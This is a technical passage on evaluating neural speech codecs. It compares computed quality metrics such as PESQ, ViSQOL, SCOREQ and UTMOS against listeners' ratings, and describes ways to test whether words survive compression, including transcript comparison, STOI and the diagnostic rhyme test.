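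In a word check, the number of clips matters more than the number of listeners. If 30 people each hear the same 30 clips, they give 900 responses, but even if they find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is still 9.5%. With the same 900 responses, three people could check each of 300 clips, and finding no errors would lower the limit to 1%.

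## Predicting listeners' ratings with computed metrics

Listening tests take time and money, so developers comparing dozens of versions of a codec mostly rely on computed metrics designed to predict listeners' ratings. The common metrics work in five different ways, and the differences explain many of their errors.

### Waveform error: SI-SDR

The simplest method subtracts one waveform from the other. Le Roux, Wisdom and colleagues (2018), in *SDR*, proposed the version that most codec papers now use, the scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio (SI-SDR). It first multiplies the original x by the number α that brings it as close as possible to the reconstruction x̂:

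α = Σₙ x(n) · x̂(n) / Σₙ x(n)²

It then counts αx as the signal and everything left over as distortion:

SI-SDR = 10 · log₁₀ [Σₙ (αx(n))² / Σₙ (αx(n) − x̂(n))²]

Without the scaling, a change in volume can raise the score without making the speech any clearer. For example, speech mixed with equally strong noise has a plain signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, and halving the volume of the whole mixture raises that to 3 dB. SI-SDR is the same at any volume. It also differs from the older SDR, which many papers compute with a toolkit that filters the original to fit the output. When Le Roux and colleagues removed most of the frequencies from a recording, its SDR was still 11.6 dB, but its SI-SDR was −4.7 dB.

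SI-SDR is a problem for codecs because it counts a phase shift as error. Suppose four samples of a tone are 2, 0, −2, 0 and the reconstruction has 1, 1, −1, −1, which is the same tone, 3 dB quieter and an eighth of a cycle late. For a 1,000 Hz tone, that delay is only an eighth of a millisecond. Here α is 4/8, or 0.5, so αx is 1, 0, −1, 0 and the rest of the reconstruction is 0, 1, 0, −1. These two parts have the same energy, so SI-SDR is 0 dB, as if half of the reconstruction's energy were noise.

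This is why the mel-based codecs that Langman and colleagues tested, which generate their own phase, scored near −23 dB. They also tried Squim, a network that estimates SI-SDR from the reconstruction alone. Squim gave the same mel-based codecs about 19 dB and the waveform codecs about 22 dB, much closer to what listeners reported. *Entropy-Guided GRVQ for Ultra-Low Bitrate Neural Speech Codec* includes SDR only as a supplementary metric because SDR is sensitive to phase.

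SI-SDR is still useful for identifying what kind of decoder a codec has. A clearly positive value means the decoder follows the original waveform, and a value far below zero on aligned files means it generates a new one.

### Models of hearing: PESQ and POLQA

PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) has been an ITU standard since 2001. It estimates how loud each difference between the two recordings would sound:

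1. It sets both recordings to a standard level and filters them. *AQP* (2021), which describes a software platform for quality metrics, explains that this stage imitates a telephone handset.
2. It aligns the two recordings in time, one stretch of speech after another.
3. It converts each short frame into loudness values in frequency bands that resemble those of the ear.
4. It subtracts the original's loudness values from the reconstruction's and ignores differences too small to hear. The rest is the disturbance.
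5. It computes a second, asymmetric disturbance, which gives added sound more weight than missing sound.
6. It averages both over the recording and combines them.

The combination is

PESQ = 4.5 − 0.1 · D − 0.0309 · A

where D is the average disturbance and A is the average asymmetric disturbance. If D is 8 and A is 20, the score is 4.5 − 0.8 − 0.62 = 3.08. *Semantic Communications for Speech Signals* (2020) gives the range of this raw score as −0.5 to 4.5. Software often converts it to the 1-to-5 scale of listeners' ratings, so a paper should say which it reports. PESQ also has a narrowband version for telephone speech and a wideband version for 16 kHz files. Even the wideband version covers nothing above 8 kHz, so a 24 kHz codec can lose its top 4 kHz without affecting the score.

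The extra weight on added sound may put neural codecs at a disadvantage, because they fill gaps with new sound where conventional codecs leave sound out. *Benchmarking Neural Speech Compression from a Rate-Distortion Perspective* (2026) compared the bit rates at which codecs reach the same score, with the neural codec FunCodec as the baseline. The conventional telephone codec EVS needed 96% fewer bits than FunCodec when scored by PESQ, but 291% more when scored by ViSQOL, another reference-based metric. Opus needed 63% fewer bits by PESQ and 320% more by ViSQOL. The choice of metric can therefore determine whether a neural or a conventional codec appears better.

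The ITU adopted PESQ's successor, POLQA, in 2011. It covers frequencies up to 14 kHz and handles varying delays better than PESQ. It also removes small pitch shifts before comparing the recordings and corrects slight flaws in the original, because listeners in an absolute rating test compare speech with an imagined ideal, not a particular recording. POLQA needs a licence, and few codec papers report it. Lanzendörfer and Grötschla, for instance, left it out because they lacked access.

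### Spectrogram similarity: ViSQOL and WARP-Q

ViSQOL, the Virtual Speech Quality Objective Listener, compares spectrograms of the original and reconstructed recordings as if they were pictures. *Zimtohrli* (2025), which presents a rival metric, traces ViSQOL's similarity measure to one developed for images. ViSQOL makes each spectrogram with filters that imitate those of the inner ear, cuts the original's spectrogram into patches, and looks for the best match to each patch near the same point in the reconstruction. In the third version, the patches last about half a second, and a second alignment step corrects small delays inside each one (Chinen, Lim and colleagues, 2020, *ViSQOL v3*).

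The similarity of a patch r from the original and its match d is, in the form that *Looking to Listen at the Cocktail Party* (2018) gives,

NSIM(r, d) = [(2μᵣμ_d + C₁) / (μᵣ² + μ_d² + C₁)] · [(σᵣ_d + C₂) / (σᵣσ_d + C₂)]

The μ terms are the average levels of the patches, σᵣ and σ_d are their standard deviations, and σᵣ_d is their covariance. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The first factor compares the levels, and the second is essentially the correlation between the two patterns. If the levels are 50 and 40 and the correlation is 0.9, the similarity is about 0.976 × 0.9, or 0.88. ViSQOL then averages the similarities and converts them to a rating between 1 and 5.

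Differences between ViSQOL scores are often small. In Google's tests of video calls, those on a good network scored 4.21 to 4.28 and those under extremely difficult conditions scored 3.72 to 3.94. ViSQOL has one mode for speech, at 16 kHz, and one for general audio, at 48 kHz, and scores from the two aren't interchangeable. Chinen and colleagues acknowledge that ViSQOL v3 doesn't solve the problem generative decoders pose for this kind of metric. In the test by Langman and colleagues, for example, HiFi-GAN got the highest ViSQOL score, 4.70, although listeners rated it lowest by a small margin.

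WARP-Q is an attempt to deal with such decoders. Their output can drift by a few milliseconds or a slight change of pitch, which listeners don't mind but which puts the frames of the two recordings out of step. Jassim, Skoglund and colleagues (2021), in *WARP-Q*, respond by letting time stretch during the comparison:

1. Convert both recordings to 16 kHz and remove the silences.
2. Compute 12 mel-cepstral coefficients per frame, from frequencies up to 5 kHz, and normalise them so that overall level and spread don't matter.
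3. Cut the reconstruction into overlapping patches of 400 milliseconds.
4. For each patch, use dynamic time warping to find the stretch of the original that matches it most cheaply.
5. Take the median of the patches' costs. A lower score is better.

WARP-Q was tested on eight versions of speech, four from neural decoders and four from conventional codecs. Its scores had an absolute correlation of 0.89 with listeners' ratings, compared with 0.71 for POLQA, 0.64 for ViSQOL and 0.49 for PESQ. On three other collections, with the kinds of damage found in telephone and internet calls, PESQ reached 0.87 to 0.91. This contrast suggests that the neural decoders caused PESQ's lower correlation in the first test. However, with only eight points, the usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.49 runs from about −0.33 to 0.89.

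### Learned distances: SCOREQ and NOMAD

The metrics so far rest on engineers' assumptions about hearing, while *SCOREQ* (Ragano, Skoglund and Hines, 2024) learns from listeners' ratings. It trains wav2vec 2.0, a network that has already learned general features of speech, to turn a clip into a vector of 256 numbers. Clips of similar quality should get vectors that are close together.

Training uses clips in threes. Suppose listeners rated three clips 4.5, 2.0 and 1.5. The second clip's rating is 0.5 away from the third's and 2.5 away from the first's, so its vector should be closer to the third's. Training penalises the network according to

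loss = D(anchor, nearer) − D(anchor, further) + m

where D is the distance between two vectors, "nearer" and "further" refer to the ratings, and m is a margin. If the second clip's vector is 1.2 from the third's and only 0.9 from the first's, and m is 0.2, the loss is 0.5. Training considers every possible three in a batch and drops those already in the right order.

SCOREQ scores a reconstruction by the distance between its vector and that of clean speech, so lower is better. The clean speech can be any clean recording, and in some tests Ragano and colleagues used 50 random audiobook clips of other speakers saying other sentences. In a codec evaluation, the original is the natural choice because it is available. A second mode uses no reference and adds a layer that predicts the rating directly from the network's features.

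The NOMAD metric, from *NOMAD* (2023), works in nearly the same way but needs no listeners for training, because it orders the clips by NSIM, ViSQOL's similarity measure. Ragano and colleagues point out that NSIM doesn't always agree with human hearing, and in their tests SCOREQ usually did better.

### Learned predictions without the original: UTMOS, NISQA and DNSMOS

Codec papers use UTMOS more than any other reference-free metric. Saeki, Xin and colleagues (*UTMOS*, 2022) built it for a contest in predicting listeners' ratings of synthetic speech. Its main network also starts from wav2vec 2.0, which turns the waveform into a vector for each frame. Further layers turn each vector into a score, and the prediction is the average score over all frames.

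The training set held 4,974 clips from 175 systems, mostly English speech synthesisers and voice converters, with eight ratings for each clip. The network learns who gave each rating, so that it can allow for strict and lenient listeners, and at test time it predicts for an average listener. One part of its training loss concerns pairs of clips:

loss = max(0, |d − d̂| − α)

Here d is the difference between the two clips' true ratings, d̂ is the predicted difference, and α is an error small enough to ignore, about one point on the five-point scale. If listeners rated two clips 4 and 3 and the network predicts 3.2 and 3.6, the true difference is 1 and the predicted one is −0.4. The error is 1.4 points, so the loss is 0.4.

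NISQA and DNSMOS also predict listeners' ratings, but they were trained on different speech. NISQA was trained on clips with simulated telephone faults, and it estimates noisiness, coloration, discontinuity and loudness as well as overall quality. Microsoft built DNSMOS to compare noise suppressors. *Do Neural Codecs Generalize?* (2026), which uses DNSMOS on codecs, notes that metrics like it may reflect how well a system suppressed noise or how good the speech sounds overall.

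Metrics that predict listeners' ratings can be much less accurate on faults unlike those in their training data. Ragano and colleagues found that NISQA's predictions correlated with listeners' ratings at 0.91 and 0.94 on telephone faults like those it was trained on, but at only 0.54 and 0.64 on two sets of synthetic speech. NORESQA-MOS, which was trained on synthetic speech, reached 0.85 and 0.91 on synthetic speech but only 0.15 on one set of noisy recordings. A neural codec may produce faults unlike those in either metric's training data. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) recommends that researchers name the predictor, justify the choice and label the result "predicted MOS", so that readers don't mistake it for a rating by listeners.

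| Metric | Needs a reference? | Better score | Sampling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-SDR | the original | higher | any |
| PESQ | the original | higher | 8 or 16 kHz |
| POLQA | the original | higher | up to 48 kHz |
| ViSQOL | the original | higher | 16 kHz (speech) or 48 kHz (audio) |
| WARP-Q | the original | lower | 16 kHz |
| SCOREQ, NOMAD | any clean speech | lower | 16 kHz |
| UTMOS, DNSMOS | no | higher | 16 kHz |
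| NISQA | no | higher | 48 kHz |

### A comparison of 45 metrics

Mack and colleagues ran the broadest test of these metrics on neural codecs. They passed 100 clean recordings through 12 codecs at various bit rates, for 17 conditions in all, and collected about seven MUSHRA-1S ratings for each of the 1,700 resulting clips. They then computed 45 metrics on the same clips.

The first column below gives the strength of each metric's Pearson correlation over the 1,700 clips. The second gives the same for the 17 codec averages, and its values are calculated from the fit of the regression lines in the paper.

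| Metric | Single clips | Codec averages |
|---|---|---|
| SCOREQ with the original | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| NOMAD | 0.83 | – |
| UTMOS | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| SCOREQ without a reference | 0.81 | – |
| WARP-Q | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| PESQ | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Every metric with a correlation above 0.8 was a trained neural network. The weakest were predictors of reverberation, which clean speech doesn't have, and measures of pitch and waveform error, including relatives of SI-SDR. Mel-cepstral distortion, a spectral comparison that many codec papers still report, was the 13th weakest of the 45, with DNSMOS just above it. NISQA was in the middle. WARP-Q had a large advantage over PESQ in its own developers' test but none in the single-clip correlations.

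For the best codecs, those above about 75 MUSHRA points, UTMOS and the other leading reference-free metrics gave all of them nearly the same score, while scores from PESQ, WARP-Q and SCOREQ with the original as a reference kept rising with listeners' ratings. Mack and colleagues suspect this happens because the metrics were trained on five-point ratings, where most excellent clips get a 5. They also suggest that the best codecs may really be equally good. Listeners in a MUSHRA-1S test hear the original and may mark down a harmless difference from it, as a reference-based metric would.

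Lower on the scale, PESQ also gave nearly equal scores to codecs that listeners rated about 35 points apart out of 100. The smallest such gap for any metric was about 10 points, for a reference-free network called SHEET-SSQA.

A metric's scores also vary less from clip to clip when it compares the reconstruction with the original recording. For the highest-quality codec examined, the version of SCOREQ that uses the original reached a narrow confidence interval after only a few clips, while the version without a reference needed more.

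These results cover clean speech only. *Evaluation*, Cisco's rules for its codec contest, lists almost identical correlations, but they come from the same kind of test on 100 clips and probably from the same data, so they don't independently confirm these results. The organisers offered contestants metric scores as a guide during development, but warned that the scores could be too high or too low for generative systems, and left the final ranking to listeners.

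### How one bad system can flatter a metric

A high correlation between a metric's scores and listeners' ratings can come almost entirely from one obviously bad-sounding system. In this invented example, six codecs each have an average MUSHRA rating from listeners and a score from a metric.

| Codec | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 86 | 82 | 78 | 74 | 70 | 20 |
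| Metric | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 1.5 |

The metric ranks B first and A, the listeners' favourite, fourth, even though the Pearson correlation is 0.97, which most papers would call excellent. Without F, the Pearson correlation drops to 0.30. Kendall's correlation is only 0.47 even with F included, because 11 of the 15 pairs are in the right order and four are not, which gives (11 − 4)/15.

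Something similar happened when Lanzendörfer and Grötschla tested four codecs and two alternative decoders for EnCodec's codes, Vocos and Multi-Band Diffusion (MBD), on 11 clips of clean speech. After screening, 11 listeners remained. MBD did much worse than the others, probably because the clips were in stereo and processing each channel separately caused audible spatial faults in its output.

| Metric | DAC | Mimi | Vocos | EnCodec | SNAC | MBD | Pearson | Kendall |
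|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOREQ (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.937 | 0.769 |
| PESQ | 3.90 | 3.27 | 3.04 | 2.66 | 2.56 | 1.82 | 0.886 | 0.721 |
| NORESQA-MOS | 4.46 | 4.42 | 4.46 | 4.42 | 4.41 | 3.09 | 0.871 | 0.420 |
| SI-SDR (dB) | 11.2 | 8.0 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 5.0 | −3.4 | 0.744 | 0.462 |
| DNSMOS | 3.88 | 3.85 | 3.88 | 3.61 | 3.77 | 3.44 | 0.683 | 0.503 |

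NORESQA-MOS has a Pearson correlation nearly as high as PESQ's, but it mostly just separates MBD from the other five and would be useless for choosing among those five. SCOREQ and PESQ have high Kendall correlations as well as high Pearson correlations, so their success doesn't depend on MBD alone.

The study also used 11 clips of speech over background sound. On these clips, correlation with listeners' ratings stayed high for PESQ (0.903) and SCOREQ (0.869) but fell to near zero for DNSMOS (−0.073), whose average scores for the six systems all lay between 2.59 and 2.77. DNSMOS lowers its score for background sound because a noise suppressor is meant to remove it. A codec is meant to keep that sound, but DNSMOS doesn't compare the output with the original, so it penalizes background sound even when the original contained it.

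### Why the studies disagree about PESQ

PESQ correlated with listeners' ratings at 0.89 in one study and 0.73 in the other. Lanzendörfer and Grötschla recommend PESQ and SCOREQ, whereas Mack and colleagues prefer trained networks for all but the best codecs. Four differences between the studies could explain the gap.

A metric is less likely to mispredict listeners' ratings when tested on six systems than on 17 conditions, because the larger set is more likely to include two codecs whose faults sound equally bad but produce different scores.

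Averaging also matters, because ratings of single clips are noisy. Saeki and colleagues report that UTMOS's correlation with listeners' ratings on the contest's English test was 0.88 for single clips and 0.93 for whole systems. In *CodecMOS-Accent*, UTMOS scores had a correlation of 0.96 with listeners' naturalness ratings when both were averaged by system. Both PESQ figures are for single clips, but one averages ratings from 11 listeners per clip and the other from about seven. Better averaging can't close the whole gap, since PESQ reached only 0.79 in the larger study even when results were averaged by codec.

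A wide range of quality also raises correlations, as the invented codec F showed. In a real example from audio coding, *AudioVMAF* (2023), ViSQOL's correlation fell from 0.771 to 0.689 when the deliberately degraded anchors were left out of one listening test. MBD probably raised PESQ's correlation somewhat in the same way. The larger study also covered a broad range, but its codecs were spread along that range instead of five being close together and one far below.

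The kind of decoder is probably the most important difference. Ten of the 17 conditions ran at 1.5 kbps or less, where a decoder has to generate much of the detail itself. The four codecs in the smaller study all ran at 2.6 kbps or more and had a positive SI-SDR, which means their output followed the original waveform. PESQ's designers assumed output of that kind. No experiment has varied these four factors one at a time, so this explanation is likely but not established.

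### Why quality scores can miss a changed word or voice

Even a metric that predicted listeners' quality ratings perfectly could miss a codec changing "coat" to "goat". UTMOS scores the output without comparing it to the original recording, so if a codec turns the woman's "coat" into the same waveform it produces when she really says "goat", both outputs must get the same score. More training data can't change this. UTMOS can miss a changed voice for the same reason.

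UTMOS's training even teaches it to disregard such a change. To get more training clips, Saeki and colleagues shifted the pitch of existing ones by up to three semitones in either direction and kept the listeners' ratings. They note that the shift changes the speaker's identity. Three semitones would raise the woman's 200 Hz pitch to 238 Hz. This makes sense for predicting naturalness, since a higher voice isn't less natural.

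The original UTMOS used a speech recogniser to transcribe each clip, then compared the transcript with those of other clips that appeared to contain the same sentence. Removing this part barely changed its accuracy, and according to *SAMOS* (2024), the widely used version doesn't have it.

*Are These Even Words?* (2025) examines "gibberish", fluent speech-like sound without real words that generative systems sometimes produce. A lip-to-speech system, which generates speech from silent video of a face, got consistently high scores from DistillMOS, another reference-free metric, because its output was acoustically clean. Comparing its speech sounds with the correct ones revealed the errors that DistillMOS missed.

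Reference-based metrics have a recording that could reveal speaker and word errors, but their designers built them to judge quality. Ragano and colleagues list speaker identity, pitch and spoken content among the factors that are irrelevant to quality and make it harder for a model to learn. SCOREQ can use a different sentence from a different person as its reference because it is trained to keep such differences out of the distance it computes. PESQ would detect the changed consonant, but only as a brief difference in loudness, and it would penalize a burst of noise of the same size equally.

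WARP-Q can miss an error in a single consonant entirely. A two-second clip gives about nine overlapping patches, and a 32-millisecond consonant falls within at most three of them. The score is the median of the patch values, so however badly those three patches match, it stays within the range of the other six.

Quality scores may still be related to other errors. *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?* (2026) correlated the average scores of many codec settings with their error rates. A good metric should give a strongly negative correlation, because higher quality should go with fewer errors.

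| Metric | Word errors in dialogues | Speaker errors in recordings of names |
|---|---|---|
| ViSQOL | −0.74 | −0.93 |
| NISQA | −0.43 | +0.49 |
| UTMOS | −0.26 | +0.32 |

ViSQOL, which compares the reconstruction with the original recording, tracked both speaker and word errors quite well. For the two reference-free metrics, better scores went with more speaker errors. ViSQOL's result is encouraging for ranking codecs, but it comes from averages over whole sets of recordings, so it doesn't show that ViSQOL can detect a single wrong word.

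### Choosing metrics

The choice of metric depends mainly on how good the codec is likely to be and whether its decoder follows the original waveform. A small pilot listening test is a better way to estimate quality than guessing from the bit rate. SI-SDR on a few aligned clips shows whether the decoder follows the waveform.

| Expected MUSHRA score | Decoder follows the waveform | Decoder generates a new waveform |
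|---|---|---|
| Below about 75 | SCOREQ with the original and UTMOS, with PESQ as a check | SCOREQ with the original and UTMOS |
| Above about 75 | SCOREQ with the original and PESQ | SCOREQ with the original, and a listening test for close results |

The division at 75 follows Mack and colleagues, who recommend reference-based metrics for the best codecs. The evidence for dividing by decoder is weaker, and is mainly that PESQ has difficulties with neural decoders. If the comparison includes a conventional codec such as Opus, PESQ and ViSQOL can each reverse the result, so neither should be the only basis for the conclusion.

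A second metric adds more information when it works differently from the first. SCOREQ and NOMAD agree so closely that Cisco dropped NOMAD from its contest, whereas SCOREQ and UTMOS can disagree, for example when a decoder produces pleasant speech that differs from the original. Developers can also use SCOREQ or NOMAD as a training loss. A codec trained this way has learned to score well on that metric, so evaluating it requires a different one.

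## Testing whether the words survived

Quality ratings and quality metrics can miss "coat" turning into "goat", so evaluators need to test the words separately. They can compare transcripts from a speech recogniser, compute an intelligibility score from the sound, or ask listeners which word they heard. A codec can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### Comparing transcripts

Transcripts are the cheapest check, and they work best with recordings of people reading a known script.

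1. Transcribe the original and the reconstruction with the same recogniser and the same settings.
2. Put the script and both transcripts into one format, with the same rules for capitals, punctuation and numbers.
3. Compute the WER of each transcript and subtract the original's from the reconstruction's.
4. Repeat with a second recogniser of a different design.
5. Listen to both clips wherever their transcripts differ.

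Skipping the formatting step can inflate the error count. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) compares Whisper's transcripts with human ones and sorts the mismatches by hand. Whisper's transcripts had only minor mismatches, such as "20" for "twenty", in 33% of utterances and real errors in 25%.

Subtracting the error rate on the originals from the rate on the reconstructions removes the recogniser's usual error rate, but it can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose the script has 1,000 words, and the recogniser gets 20 wrong in the originals and 26 wrong in the reconstructions, a difference of six words, or 0.6 percentage points. If only 12 of the errors are the same in both, the reconstructions have 14 new errors and are missing 8 old ones, and an evaluator should listen to all 22.

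If there is no script, a transcript of the original recording can be used instead. *WaveRVQ* (2026) uses Whisper to make these transcripts because its test recordings came without any. Whisper's mistakes then become part of the reference. If the original word is "coat" but Whisper transcribes it as "goat", a reconstruction that says "goat" counts as correct and one that says "coat" counts as wrong.

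A second recogniser helps because recognisers have different weaknesses. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), four recognisers left out 26 to 32% of the words in 16 whispered clips, while the others left out at most 3%. If a codec made a voice breathier, one of those four might drop words that any listener would catch. Recognisers can also add words, and *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) collects phrases that Whisper produced from recordings without speech. Only listening can settle whether the codec or the recogniser caused an error.

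### How a recogniser can hide a wrong sound

A recogniser's output depends on the sound and on which words usually occur together. In the classic formulation, it chooses the words W with the highest value of

P(sound | W) × P(W)

where the first factor measures how well the words fit the sound and the second how likely they are in the language. Suppose the codec has changed the consonant, and the sound now fits "goat" three times as well as "coat". If "Leave the coat by the door" is 20 times as likely as the same sentence with "goat", the combined odds are 20 to 3 in favour of "coat". The transcript is then correct and the WER is zero, although the reconstruction contains the wrong sound. Whisper doesn't compute the two factors separately, but it predicts each piece of text from the audio and the text so far, which can have the same effect.

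*PEDBench* (Shi, Rackauckas and colleagues, 2026) measured how much context affects whether models identify errors in speech sounds. Each of its 361 sets has a synthesised word with one wrong or missing speech sound, then the same word with the same error in a sentence and in a longer passage. Each model wrote down the speech sounds it detected, and the table gives the share of errors it identified correctly.

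| Model | Word alone | In a sentence | In a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 71.7% | 23.9% | 15.6% |
| GPT-Audio-1.5 | 72.0% | 58.0% | 49.4% |
| ZIPA-CTC, a phoneme recogniser | 78.7% | 81.5% | 84.7% |

Gemini and GPT-Audio, which are general-purpose models that handle both speech and text, missed far more errors when the word appeared in context, even though they were told to output sounds, not words. ZIPA-CTC, which outputs only speech sounds, did slightly better with context than without.

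ZIPA-CTC also marked about one in ten correct sounds as wrong, so in the passages its false alarms far outnumbered the real errors. For a codec test, an evaluator can reduce this problem by running the phoneme recogniser on the original too and checking only where the two outputs differ. Counting these differences gives a phone error rate, which covers wrong, missing and added speech sounds as WER does for words. *Myovox* (2026), which describes a system that reads speech from facial muscles, computes this rate without a dictionary or a language model, so that it measures only how well the system identifies sounds.

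If no phoneme recogniser is available for the language, it is useful to run wav2vec 2.0 alongside Whisper, because wav2vec 2.0's errors can be easier to spot. In an Akan example from *Benchmarking Akan ASR Models Across Domain-Specific Datasets* (2025), Whisper transcribed the biblical name "Nebukadnezar" as the plausible-looking "Neburankan", while wav2vec 2.0 transcribed it as "NebukaX".

### Phoneme hallucination at 187.5 bps

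Yi and Kim studied phoneme hallucination in a codec with a very low bitrate. The codec encodes the output of HuBERT, a network that learned general features of speech from unlabelled recordings. It produces 25 codes a second, each from a codebook of 32 entries, which takes 125 bps, and uses another 62.5 bps for pitch. English has about 40 speech sounds, so they can't each have their own entry.

Yi and Kim trained the codec on LJSpeech, a collection of recordings by a single reader, and tested it on texts that were not in the training data. They compared four variants. The baseline's decoder learned from the mel distance and the adversarial and feature-matching losses, while its encoder stayed fixed. The other three then had further training, each with one extra loss:

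- The recogniser loss uses a small version of Whisper. Whisper transcribes the original, then receives the reconstruction, and the loss measures how poorly it predicts the original's transcript from that.
- The text loss compares features of the reconstructed speech with a language model's representation of the script.
- The feature loss compares the HuBERT features before and after compression. It doesn't use the decoder's sound at all.

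With the usual measure of prediction error, the recogniser loss is

loss = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | x̂, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

where x̂ is the reconstruction and w₁ to w_N are the pieces of the original's transcript. If Whisper gives "coat" a probability of 0.9, that word adds 0.11 to the sum. At a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.30. Unlike a mel distance, this loss can be large because of one short consonant.

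| Variant at 187.5 bps | PESQ | WER (Whisper) | WER (wav2vec 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 4.64 | 0.95% | 1.74% |
| Recogniser loss | 1.35 | 1.45% | 4.56% |
| Text loss | 1.39 | 2.34% | 7.13% |
| Baseline | 1.35 | 3.04% | 8.82% |
| Feature loss | 1.42 | 3.33% | 11.2% |

The variant with the best PESQ had the most word errors, and the one with the fewest word errors tied for the worst PESQ. All four PESQ scores are close together near the bottom of the scale, so the safest conclusion is that PESQ didn't predict word errors here. With a 64-entry codebook, at 212.5 bps, the feature-loss variant again had the best PESQ and the most word errors.

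Listeners' ratings agreed with the WER. Eighteen English speakers rated how well each clip matched its text, from 1 (no matching words) to 7 (a perfect match). The variant with the recogniser loss scored highest, followed by the one with the text loss. The other two scored lower, with no significant difference between them. In a separate test, 11 audio experts rated how similar each reconstruction sounded to the original. They gave the three variants with an extra loss about the same score, so the differences in the words showed up only in the test that asked about them.

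Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 ranked the four variants in the same order. This agreement matters because a codec trained with one version of Whisper might have an unfair advantage when tested with another. But the size of the increase in errors depended heavily on the recogniser. The feature-loss variant's error rate was 2.4 percentage points above the originals' with Whisper and 9.5 points above with wav2vec 2.0. Whisper probably corrected some of the wrong sounds, but wav2vec 2.0 may also be worse at transcribing synthesised speech in general.

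That experiment covers one voice at a bit rate far below that of most codecs, but *PhoenixCodec* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar conflict between quality and word accuracy at 1 kbps. Adding an adversarial loss and feature matching after initial training without them raised UTMOS from 2.99 to 3.29, but also raised WER from 7.47% to 8.86%. In another experiment, the researchers added noisy recordings to the training data and trained the codec to produce clean speech from them. On clean test recordings, UTMOS rose from 2.13 to 2.39 and WER from 5.89% to 8.52%. At 6 kbps, the same change left WER almost unchanged at 3.35%. Wrong words therefore seem to be a risk mainly at low bit rates, as one would expect if the decoder is filling in details that the code leaves out.

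Long frames are the other suspected cause of phoneme hallucination. Each Mimi frame lasts 80 milliseconds. Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026), in *Probing the phon\*, representations of the Mimi codebooks*, found that speech sounds in their two main test sentences lasted 74 and 82 milliseconds on average, so one frame often covers parts of several sounds. When they passed speech through Mimi, wav2vec 2.0's WER rose from 19.4% to 49.3%. They tested only eight sentences from one speaker and attribute the rise to a mismatch between these recordings and Mimi's training data, so the result is weak evidence of how often Mimi gets words wrong in general.

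### STOI

STOI (short-time objective intelligibility) estimates intelligibility by comparing how the energy in each frequency band rises and falls in the original and the reconstruction. It does not recognise any words.

1. Convert both files to 10 kHz and remove the parts where the original is silent.
2. Measure the level in 15 frequency bands every 12.8 milliseconds. The bands are centred between 150 and about 3,800 Hz.
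3. Cut each band into overlapping segments of 30 frames, or 384 milliseconds.
4. Scale each segment of the reconstruction to the original's level, and cap very large differences.
5. Compute the correlation between the two versions of each segment.
6. Average the correlations over all bands and segments.

If a band's levels in the original are 1, 3 and 2 and the reconstruction's are 2, 6 and 4, the correlation is 1, because the pattern is the same. If the reconstruction's levels are 2, 4 and 6, the peak has moved and the correlation falls to 0.5.

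These patterns are a good guide to how much noise or distortion obscures speech, which STOI was designed to measure. STOI is less suited to detecting a consonant that is clear but wrong. A 32-millisecond consonant covers two or three of the 30 frames in a segment, and the final score averages all the segments in the clip. STOI also excludes frequencies above about 4,300 Hz, where much of the energy of an "s" lies. ESTOI, a related metric, also compares the pattern across bands but covers the same frequencies.

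### The diagnostic rhyme test

The diagnostic rhyme test (DRT) measures whether human listeners can identify words. A listener hears one word, without a sentence to help them guess it, and chooses which of two written words they heard. The two words differ in a single consonant, such as "coat" and "goat".

With two choices, someone who hears nothing useful still gets half the answers right. The score corrects for this:

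DRT score = 100 × (R − W) / (R + W)

where R is the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones. If a listener gets 90 of 96 items right and 6 wrong, the score is 100 × 84/96, or 87.5. The formula assumes that for every wrong guess there was one lucky guess. Six wrong answers imply 12 guesses, so the listener really heard 84 of the 96 words.

Random guessing gives 0 on average, and getting every item wrong gives −100. A strongly negative score for a word means that listeners clearly heard the other word. An unclear consonant would give a score near 0.

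The standard English list has 96 pairs, which test six features of consonants.

| Feature | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voicing | whether the vocal folds vibrate | goat / coat |
| Nasality | whether air flows through the nose | meat / beat |
| Sustention | whether the sound flows or starts with a blockage | shoes / choose |
| Sibilation | whether there is a strong hiss | sing / thing |
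| Graveness | whether the energy is weighted towards low or high frequencies | fin / thin |
| Compactness | whether the energy is concentrated in the middle frequencies or spread out | key / tea |

A separate score for each feature can show which kinds of consonants a codec damages. But the test doesn't cover vowels, and a codec may do better on the test's isolated words than on quick, slurred conversation.

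*Crowdsourced multilingual speech intelligibility testing* (2024) adapts the DRT for online listeners. Each session covers one codec and, in English, one word from each of the 96 pairs. Listeners must be native speakers with headphones, pass a hearing test with spoken digits in noise, and correctly answer more than 80% of 20 undistorted check items. About 20 people answer each item, which is enough to give each recording its own score.

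The results were repeatable. For Spanish speech through a telephone codec, one group scored 91.2, then 92.4 when most of them retook the test, and a new group scored 91.4. Compared with uncoded speech, the codec lowered scores by 4.3 points for online listeners and 1.2 points for listeners in a quiet room, so scores from the two settings are not interchangeable. Two English codecs ranked in the same order online as in published laboratory results.

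### Do the computed scores agree with listeners?

*Benchmarking Neural Speech Codec Intelligibility with SITool* (Leschanowsky, Lakshminarayana and colleagues, 2025) ran the DRT on 13 codec conditions with 82 listeners, then computed STOI, ESTOI and Whisper's WER on the same words. As a control, it included synthesised words in which a cough replaced the consonant that distinguishes the pair. These scored 0.8 on the DRT, close to the 0 expected from guessing.

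The unprocessed recordings scored only 92 for male speakers and 85 for female speakers. Some of the errors came from pairs such as "fin" and "thin", which listeners often confused even without a codec. A DRT therefore needs to include the original recordings, just as a WER test does, so that errors already present without the codec aren't attributed to it.

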